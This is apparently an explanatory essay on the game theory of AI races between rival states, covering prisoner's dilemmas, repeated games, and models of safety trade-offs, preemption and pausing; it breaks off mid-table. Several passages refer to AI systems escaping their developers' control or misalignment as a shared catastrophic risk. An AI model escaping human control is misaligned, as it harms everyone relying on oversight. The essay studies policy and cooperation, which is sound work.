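# Advanced AI and Cooperation Among States: The Game-Theoretic Case For and Against Positive-Sum Outcomes

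## States, games and the two ways AI enters them

Companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, are building increasingly capable AI systems, and their governments see the technology as a source of national power. A state that got far enough ahead might gain a lasting military or economic advantage. The same systems might also raise incomes everywhere, or escape their developers' control and endanger everyone. Researchers can use international relations and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study whether rival states can cooperate in this situation and end up better off than if they had raced one another.

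The game theory used here is older than the problem of advanced AI. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get the credit for the field's best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, which they tried out on two colleagues in 1950 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). By the 1970s political scientists were using it to explain arms races.

### Agreements without an enforcer

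When a firm breaks a contract, the other side can go to a court whose rulings are backed by police. States have no such authority above them. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, as a result, a policy that benefits every state when all adopt it can be ruinous for a state that adopts it alone. Because every government knows this, they may all end up worse off than they needed to be, even if none of them wants more than it already has. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means it lasts as long as each party expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

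Jervis noted that even a government that means to keep its word cannot bind its successors, and that new leaders and new dangers emerge. A deal that both sides want today can fail because both foresee that one of them will later have reason to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

States still cooperate. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, described the view that states can set up effective joint controls without a common power over them, and quoted Brian Barry's remark that economic relations in particular leave a good deal of room for stable expectations.

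### AI as the object and AI as the tool

States may need to agree about AI itself, including how fast to develop it, how much safety work to do first, and whether to stop at some level of ability. In this role, AI resembles the warships and missiles covered by earlier arms control.

States can also use AI to make or break agreements of any kind, on fisheries or tariffs as much as on AI itself. A foreign ministry might use a system to look for treaty terms that both sides could accept, search satellite images for violations, or negotiate on its behalf. It might equally use one to find loopholes or plan a surprise move.

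The two questions can have different answers, since AI could be very hard to limit by treaty but still very useful for limiting other things. They are also related, because an AI system that was good at spotting hidden data centres would make a treaty on AI easier to police.

### The game played once

Suppose two rival states can each either race or restrain. To race is to develop AI as fast as possible, accepting less safety to be first. To restrain (some writers say "pace") is to slow or pause development so that safety work can keep up. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to each state, and higher is better.

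| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| State A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Nobody has measured these values. For a game played once only their order matters; the sizes start to matter when the game repeats.

If State B restrains, State A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, when no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both racing is the only equilibrium in the table, because a state that restrains can always gain by switching to racing, from 3 to 5 if the other restrains and from 0 to 1 if the other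 races. Promising beforehand to restrain does not help, because a state can still get 5 by racing while the other restrains. Taking turns at racing alone would also be worse than mutual restraint, since it averages only 2.5 each.

That is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Jervis found a near-perfect example in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built a line, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, the two lines would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum's author favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side might build.

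An AI race has this structure only if mutual racing leaves the racers worse off than mutual restraint, as in the matrix, where they get 1 each instead of 3. Otherwise there is no dilemma to escape. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race that also rewards speed but whose per-round payoffs don't meet this condition. Unsafe development moves a player forward 1.5 steps and safe development one step. Unsafe play also earns more in each round whatever the opponent does. It earns 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. But two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn only 1 each. The harm from unsafe development comes only at the end, as a risk of a setback for whoever wins or ties.

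### The game played again and again

States rarely interact only once. Suppose they play the same game repeatedly, and let δ (delta) be the weight each state puts on the next round relative to the current one. If δ is 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 points now. δ can represent either patience or the probability that there will be a next round, and the mathematics is nearly the same for both, according to the Stanford entry.

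Now let each state adopt a simple policy: restrain until the other races, then race for ever. A state that keeps to restraint gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A state that breaks away gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cheating gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so it benefits only a state that gives the next round less than half the weight of this one. The threat is credible because once both states are racing, neither gains by stopping alone. It is also the harshest threat possible in this game, since a state can always get at least 1 point by racing.

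*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. Defection in every period is the only equilibrium until the discount factor reaches one half, when many others appear.

The threshold rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 21 instead of 5, δ would have to reach (21 − 3)/(21 − 1) = 0.9. This is a familiar concern in models of AI competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

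Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both states know which round is the last. If they know the game ends after round ten, nothing can punish a cheat in that round, so both race in it. Round nine then has no cooperative future to protect, so both race there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A state that expects one decisive breakthrough to settle the contest is close to this position. According to the Stanford entry, however, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games with no known end, until the last few rounds. In the AI-race experiment, each round after the fifth had a 0.2 chance of ending the game, so players could not know in advance which round would be the last.

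The general result is the folk theorem. If players care enough about the future, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided it gives each player more than that player could guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the table, each state can guarantee itself a payoff of 1, so any feasible pair of average payoffs qualifies if both are above 1.

Repetition makes restraint possible but not necessarily likely, because permanent racing is still an equilibrium. So is a lopsided arrangement in which both states restrain themselves in odd rounds and only B does in even rounds, which gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. If δ is about 0.85 or higher, B does better by accepting this arrangement than by triggering permanent racing. The states must therefore bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, which is hard when A prefers the one that gives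 it 4 and B prefers one that gives it 3.

All this assumes that each state can see what the other did. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, called the ability to tell cooperation from defection "recognition". *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which the theorem still holds when players see only noisy public signals of one another's moves. The central condition is that, for any two players, there is some combination of strategies under which a deviation by one changes the probabilities of the signals differently from a deviation by the other. If a jump in world demand for AI chips could as easily come from cheating in one country as in another, the other states do not know whom to punish.

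AI tools could make the traces clearer by improving detection, or fainter by improving concealment. Software might also replace some of the threats, because one program can read another's code before it acts. The Stanford entry describes programs by Peter Danielson that cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against a program that always defects. Game theorists call an equilibrium among programs that can read each other's code a program equilibrium.

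### Other games from the same table

A situation is positive-sum when some outcome leaves every party better off than another available outcome, as when each gets 3 instead of 1. For example, when Ethiopia asked for guarantees that a neighbouring territory would not join its enemies after independence, a spokesman for the territory pointed to the railway between them, which served both and earned revenue the territory could not do without. Even in a positive-sum situation, two states can agree that a deal would help both and still quarrel over how to divide the gains.

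A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. A stable climate is an example. A country that burns less coal bears the cost, but every country shares the benefit. Suppose four states can each pay into a fund that triples every contribution and divides the result equally among them. A state that pays in 1 gets 0.75 back, so it loses 0.25 by contributing, while the four together gain 2.

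The prisoner's dilemma becomes a milder game, the trust dilemma or stag hunt, if racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a state that rushed ahead would bear much of the danger itself. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, and racing is still the best reply to racing. Jervis gives the example of disarmament, where every state would most like all to disarm, but each keeps its weapons for fear that another will keep its own. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. A hazard that one developer creates for everyone can push the game in this direction. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that higher risk can widen the conditions under which pacing is an equilibrium, and never narrows them.

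If mutual racing in the original table is worth −1 instead of 1, a state that is certain its rival will race does best to give way and take 0, so each state tries to convince the other that it will never yield. This game is called chicken. De Gaulle played it successfully when he threatened to break up the Common Market unless his partners met his demands. They valued the market too much to test his threat, and Jervis took the episode as a warning that a state can use large shared benefits to extort its partners.

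### Arming for safety

Fear can produce a race between states that want only to be left alone. Jervis defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a navy that could keep its sea lanes open, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut their trade. The dilemma eases when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, and when defence is easier than attack.

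Jervis argued that cooperation becomes likelier if the payoff for mutual cooperation (3) or for being cheated (0) rises, if the payoff for cheating (5) or for mutual defection (1) falls, or if each side has more reason to expect restraint from the other. If the 1 falls below the 0, the game becomes chicken. He thought the 0 contributed most to the dilemma, because a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American officials disagreed on this point when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the country had enough margin to let the Soviet Union go first, while advocates expected catastrophe if it did.

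Jervis argues that inspection helps because it gives warning, and that dividing one large bargain into many small ones helps because a single betrayal then does little harm. But understanding the dilemma can also lead states to reassure an aggressor, as British leaders tried to do in the 1930s when they took Hitler for a man with limited grievances.

Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, reduced much of this to shared interests, the "shadow of the future" and the number of players. The gaps between the payoffs in the table represent shared interests, and δ represents the shadow of the future. Cooperation is easier with few players because a cheat is easier to identify, and because in a large group a return to racing punishes the states that cooperated as well as those that cheated. Axelrod and Keohane added that perceptions, which a payoff table cannot supply,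 are often decisive.

Five views of advanced AI start from these same ideas. Some writers hold that rivalry forces states to race. Others argue that a shared danger makes restraint rational, or that the gains from AI are large enough to make an agreement worthwhile. Among those who treat AI as a tool, some expect capable systems to find and keep agreements that diplomats could not, and others expect the same systems to make cooperation harder. The five views differ mainly on whether rivals can check each other's restraint, whether AI helps parties bargain, whether people and AI agents will contribute to public goods, and how governments actually behave.

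## The case that rivalry forces states to race

Governments may understand the dangers of an AI race and race anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if the alternative is lagging behind a rival. The wartime atomic bomb project is a partial precedent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that Edward Teller feared a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay. But the government did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

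In its strongest form, the argument that rivalry forces states to race applies even when leaders are not reckless. If coming first brings a large prize and safety work takes time, each state's best response to the other is to take risks that both would rather avoid.

### A lead divided by enmity

In a simple prisoner's dilemma, a state either races or holds back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each competitor chooses how much safety to give up. The competitors are "teams", which could be companies or states. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

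The winning team's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is that team's enmity towards the winner. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and since its AI would then work with about that probability, winning is worth almost s − Δ. The follower therefore stays behind only if

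(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. This matches the paper's result, and Emery-Xu and colleagues get the same expression as a special case of their own model. They add that the follower's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's. When the leader falls short of total safety, the follower's safety is therefore exactly Δ below the leader's. Their scores are then equal, and the leader would lose if it were any safer.

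With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60 percent, which is still very high.

Both teams can see that this is a bad result. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader expects 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both chose total safety, the leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5. But the follower could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and expect almost 0.8. The leader would have to cut its own safety in reply, and the cuts would continue until the expected payoffs fell to 0.4 and 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through gradual cuts like these. At an enmity of 1 the result is worse still, because the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, however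 safe the leader is, and so has no reason of its own to want a safer race.

The score c − s assumes that each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which also treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, makes this kind of trade-off an explicit condition. In its account, competition drives safety to the minimum if alignment, the work of making a system do what people intend, slows the growth of its capabilities. Some safety work probably also makes systems more dependable and so more useful, which would offset part of the lost performance. If each unit of safety lowered performance by only half a unit, the same algebra would give the leader a safety of Δ/(0.5e), so a lead of 0.2 at full enmity would produce a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Reducing the performance lost to safety therefore has the same effect as lengthening the lead, and if the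 loss were small enough, the race would do no harm.

### Why more rivals, more enmity and more knowledge add danger

Armstrong and colleagues go on to ask how dangerous the race is before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They draw each team's capability at random, with equal chances, from between 0 and a maximum µ (mu). Since cutting corners can add at most 1 to a score, a high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. They then compare three states of information: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

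| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the danger because a team that values a rival's success less has less to lose by gambling. Extra teams raise it because each has a smaller chance of winning safely, and because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams alone would be. But extra teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams gamble in that situation and a weak team is less likely to win in a field of five.

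More information can make a disaster more likely, which surprised the model's creators. A team that knows nothing about capabilities, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the outcome, so it cuts few. A team that knows only its own capability will take risks if it is weak. A disaster then usually requires every team to be weak, because otherwise a strong, careful team wins. When all capabilities are public, a disaster requires only that the top two teams be close, however strong they are. At high µ, this is more common than every team being weak, so public knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the table's first two rows. In the third row, where µ is lower, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

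Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the first condition, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. If they were right, the model implies that the race becomes more dangerous as the field matures.

### Races that luck can decide

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by letting a state with performance k₁ (its capability minus its safety) beat one with performance k₂ with probability

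exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A state ahead by 0.1 wins about 62 percent of the time if m is 5, and more than 99 percent of the time if m is 50. When m is low, giving up a little safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, so states give up very little.

They prove that when states know only their own capability or no one's, disaster becomes more likely as decisiveness rises, unless the risk is zero to begin with. For the case where every state's capability is public, they prove only that disaster is more likely when the better performer is certain to win than when performance hardly matters.

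Whether openness helps also depends on decisiveness, m. With a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when it is below. In a decisive race, two states that discover they are close will cut safety to get ahead of each other. When luck matters more, close rivals have less reason to do this, and a greater danger comes from weak states that gamble because they cannot see how far behind they are. Early openness in AI could therefore help and late openness could do harm, although nobody has a way to measure m.

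The early histories of nuclear weapons and missiles suggest that rivalry can push states to race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US and British governments were much surer how to build one. Secrecy and spending grew, and the United States eventually conducted the first test despite Edward Teller's worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its own arsenal. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that proof of the true Soviet position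 might have prevented the race.

These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, though, and do not test it. The missile story is good evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can start a build-up, but much weaker evidence about whether either side took more risks with safety, which is what the model is about.

Two of their extensions give more pessimistic results. If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, so both become less careful. Even a state that cares a great deal about avoiding disaster, as they expect democracies to, will cut back on safety when its rival cares less.

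### How much of the prize goes to the winner

In these models, enmity is high when states are hostile to each other, but also when the technology is so powerful that losing would be ruinous. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even bitter rivals would not take great risks to build the next fighter jet first. Much of the argument for racing therefore depends on how long the winner's advantage would last.

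The usual candidate for such a prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental work. RAND, an American research organisation, has set out two views of an early lead in AGI. In the first, rivals invest and imitate, so the lead erodes and only the speed is uncertain. In the second, the leader uses AGI to entrench itself permanently. Nuclear weapons may also limit what the winner gains. If a state that lost the race could still use its nuclear weapons to deter the winner from destroying it, enmity would probably be well below 1. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, examines how the race relates to the nuclear revolution.

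However, states act on what they expect, so they can race for a prize that does not exist. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Karl Mueller argues that seeing the competition as winner-takes-all has bad consequences of its own, because it draws attention away from keeping the race stable. The formula Δ/e partly supports him. If two governments came to believe that losing was half as bad as they had thought, the leader would double its safety, up to the maximum of 1, even without a treaty.

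A random draw of capabilities also leaves out some of the differences between rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a leader and a laggard, and finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a longer lead never increases the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that earlier work by Stafford and others found this only when enmity was low, and that a wider gap raised the risk when enmity was high, presumably because a desperate laggard has little to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also includes unequal players and luck, and finds that self-interest can lead the players to a moratorium.

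### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the danger of a catastrophe, however large, would not by itself stop the race if the catastrophe would strike both sides equally.

Two states can each deploy an AGI system worth V, at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability π (pi). If it is not, each state loses D, whichever of them deployed it. A state that deploys second keeps a share S of the value, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are

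leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, it cancels out. Leading is better as soon as V exceeds what Tan calls the preemption threshold,

I / ((1 − 2S)π),

and D does not appear in it. Leading is better than getting nothing only when V exceeds a second number, the survival threshold:

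(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Between the two lies the "suicide region", where a state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose, as an invented example, that I is 10, π is one half, D is 100 and S is zero. The suicide region then runs from the preemption threshold of 20 to the survival threshold of 120. If AGI is worth 70, a state expects to lose 25 by deploying and 50 by watching its rival deploy, so it deploys. If the catastrophe doubles to 200, both expected losses rise by 50, to 75 and 100. Deploying is still better by 25, and the suicide region now runs from 20 to 220. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire survives. A bigger catastrophe deters there because it makes striking worse without making waiting worse.

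A state has more reason to race if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4. With D at 100, it sees an extra benefit of 10 in going first, which Tan calls the saviour premium, and its preemption threshold falls from 20 to zero. The premium grows with D, so a state that fears catastrophe more moves sooner.

The argument's weakness is that Tan compares leading only with following a rival that deploys, and never with both states holding back. In the example, neither state loses anything if neither deploys, which is better than losing 25. A state confident that its rival would wait should therefore wait too, so the situation looks more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma. The size of D matters a great deal to the decision to wait.

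Tan answers that the race has already begun and a state must take its rival's acceleration as given. Tan uses this assumption to distinguish the paper from a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. One could also defend Tan by reasoning backwards. If both states expect the value of AGI to pass 120 one day, each expects the other to deploy then and would rather move slightly earlier. The same logic can pull the date forward until the value is near 20. But Tan derives the thresholds from the payoffs at the end of the race and leaves the best time to deploy for later work. As it stands, the model shows why a state would not wait alone but does not rule out two states waiting together.

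The result also depends heavily on there being a single winner. In the example, a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until AGI was worth 220. If the follower could count on getting about 45 percent of the value, the preemption threshold would rise to the same 220, and with an equal split neither state would gain by going first. Getting the winner to keep a promise to share is a separate commitment problem.

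Tan is also pessimistic about "warning shots", limited accidents that might frighten governments into caution. Such an accident would raise their estimate of D, but D cancels out, and the accident could even speed up a state that thinks it is the safer of the two. This conclusion has the same gap as the rest of the argument, because a higher D would make mutual waiting more attractive to states that had some way to trust each other.

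### Sabotage as the stable outcome

States can also try to stop each other. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other. This equilibrium depends on sabotage being feasible and worthwhile. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Such resilience would make sabotage less worthwhile.

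Root then adds three complications in turn: AGI breakthroughs might produce "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance, the two states might play repeatedly, or they might be able to strike first. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

Repetition is the surprising item in that list, since repeated play can also sustain restraint. But RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* points out that if rivals interact only until AGI arrives, the time they expect to have for punishing a defector shrinks as they come to believe AGI is near.

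States can also end up racing when they are free to change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose their speed at every moment and can pause whenever they like. If the firms start level, then under some conditions on risk and discounting, the only equilibrium outcome is that both race permanently. Faster safety research favours restraint in this model, but under one simple assumption about the hazard, the racing equilibrium remains even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

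In Root's last version, dangers such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others accumulate as the two states advance. These dangers could create conditions for the United States and China to cooperate on nonproliferation, though an agreement to keep AGI from third parties would not necessarily slow the two states themselves.

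## The case that shared danger makes restraint rational

A state that loses control of a powerful AI system endangers itself as well as its rival. In several recent models based on this shared danger, selfish players can have good reason to hold back. The danger has to be large enough, though, and each side usually has to believe that the other fears it too.

### How a shared loss changes the payoffs

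In the basic game, each state gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 5 and leaves its rival with 0. Suppose now that any racing, even by one state, gives both an expected loss of 3. This could be a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 30. Subtracting 3 from every outcome with a racer in it gives this table:

| | State B restrains | State B races |
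|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −3, B gets 2 |
| State A races | A gets 2, B gets −3 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets −3 by restraining and −2 by racing. The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma, in which both restraining and both racing are equilibria. A state should restrain if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do so.

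The larger the danger, the less a state needs to trust its rival for restraint to be rational. If the loss is L instead of 3, a state should show restraint when its rival's chance of doing the same is at least 1/(L − 1), which is 10 percent when L is 11. But no value of L makes restraint the best reply to a rival that is certain to race. In that case the state suffers the loss whether or not it races, as in Tan's model of preemption, and racing still gains it 1 point.

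That changes if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose mutual racing lowers each state's payoff by another 2, to −4. If B races, A now gets −3 by restraining and −4 by racing, so restraint is A's best choice whatever B does. Any extra loss greater than 1 would have the same effect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give reasons to expect that racing makes AI development more dangerous. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI systems before the next arrives, so they learn less about safety from each. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety work. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the counterargument that once a rival is racing, most of the danger already exists and joining in adds only a little. They take no position on what a state should do if it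 is certain that its rival will race. The case for restraint is therefore stronger when the rival is restrained than when it is racing.

### Two firms that can slow down at any time

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (September 2026) model two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any moment, as real competitors can. Their only comment about states is that they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

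Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that existing research and institutions can keep safe, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A firm's capability therefore grows faster than the threshold if it races, and at the same rate if it moves at speed g.

A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It could then come at any moment, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters arrive, stays the same or rises as that firm gets further ahead of safety. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems remain too capable until safety catches up.

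Before any disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race to a chosen distance above safety and then wait for either safety or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause.

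The equilibrium strategy profile depends on the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise. The table shows the cutoffs when α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, for firms that respond only to current capabilities and safety.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | The racing profile is an equilibrium, and level firms at the threshold cannot pace permanently |
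| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both profiles are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | The pacing profile is an equilibrium, and the racing profile is not |

The lower cutoff is the hazard at which two level firms do equally well whether both pace or both race. Suppose they discount future profits at a rate of 3. If they pace, profits grow at a rate of 0.5, so their future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times the current rate of profit. If they race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so their future is worth 1/(3 − 1 + hazard), which is also 0.4 when the hazard is 0.5. At any lower hazard, either firm would leave a pacing arrangement.

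The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader at the threshold whose rival always races. If the leader slows from speed 1 to 0.5, it gives up half a unit of capability per unit of time, which reduces its profit growth by 1 when α is 2. Slowing also removes the hazard for as long as the leader stays level with safety, so slowing is the better choice if the hazard is above 1.

These are large risks. A hazard of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of disaster in the time it takes two racing firms to multiply their profits by about 2.7. But the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to society, and a government would presumably count at least the harm to its own population. The cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2 with faster safety research (a g of 0.9), because a firm that keeps level with safety sacrifices less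 growth.

Between the cutoffs, the firms face something like a trust dilemma. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, both would prefer to pace. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets 0.3448 (again as a multiple of its current rate of profit) by racing at once, and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing. This small difference is enough to keep the race going.

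The model supports an early slowdown much more strongly than a late one. If the firms are already far above the safety threshold, they race even under the pacing profile, because a pause would sacrifice a great deal of growth and still leave them exposed to danger for a long time.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. In an extension of the model, each firm's new capability stays secret for a fixed lag before it becomes public, earns profits and creates danger. A firm that cheats can race for the whole lag before its rival reacts, which gives it a lead equal to the lag times (1 − g). It keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

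With the numbers above, the formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. If a unit were a year, these limits would be about seven months and one month. The lag matters only between the two cutoffs, because pacing fails below the lower one and survives above the upper one however long the lag is. However, the extension assumes that a secret system is harmless until release. Cheating would be less attractive if the system could cause a disaster earlier.

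Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research. Rival states would find this harder to accept, because monitoring a pause can reveal other secrets.

### How bad a catastrophe has to look

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and colleagues that has not yet been peer reviewed, allows it to be much worse. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all economically relevant mental work, or to pause and maximise safety.

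The result depends on four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W.
- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), determines how far luck can offset a difference in capability or speed.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states, so each gets −C in a catastrophe.

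A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. Even when the states pause, one of them still wins by building superintelligence safely.

If two equally capable states both pause, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but winning is then worth only 0.85 − 0.15C on average. Racing stops being worthwhile once C reaches about 1.6, which means that a catastrophe is worse than losing by about 1.6 times the difference between winning and losing.

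Below 1.6, both states race, in what Roussel and colleagues call the "Preemption" world. From 1.6 to about 8.9, in the "Trust" world, each will pause if the other does. Above 8.9, in "Safe Harmony", each pauses whatever the other does. A fourth world, "Subversion", arises when one state is well ahead, and there the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

The formulas in the paper's appendix show how the two thresholds move for equally capable states when one assumption changes at a time:

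| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, risk from racing 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
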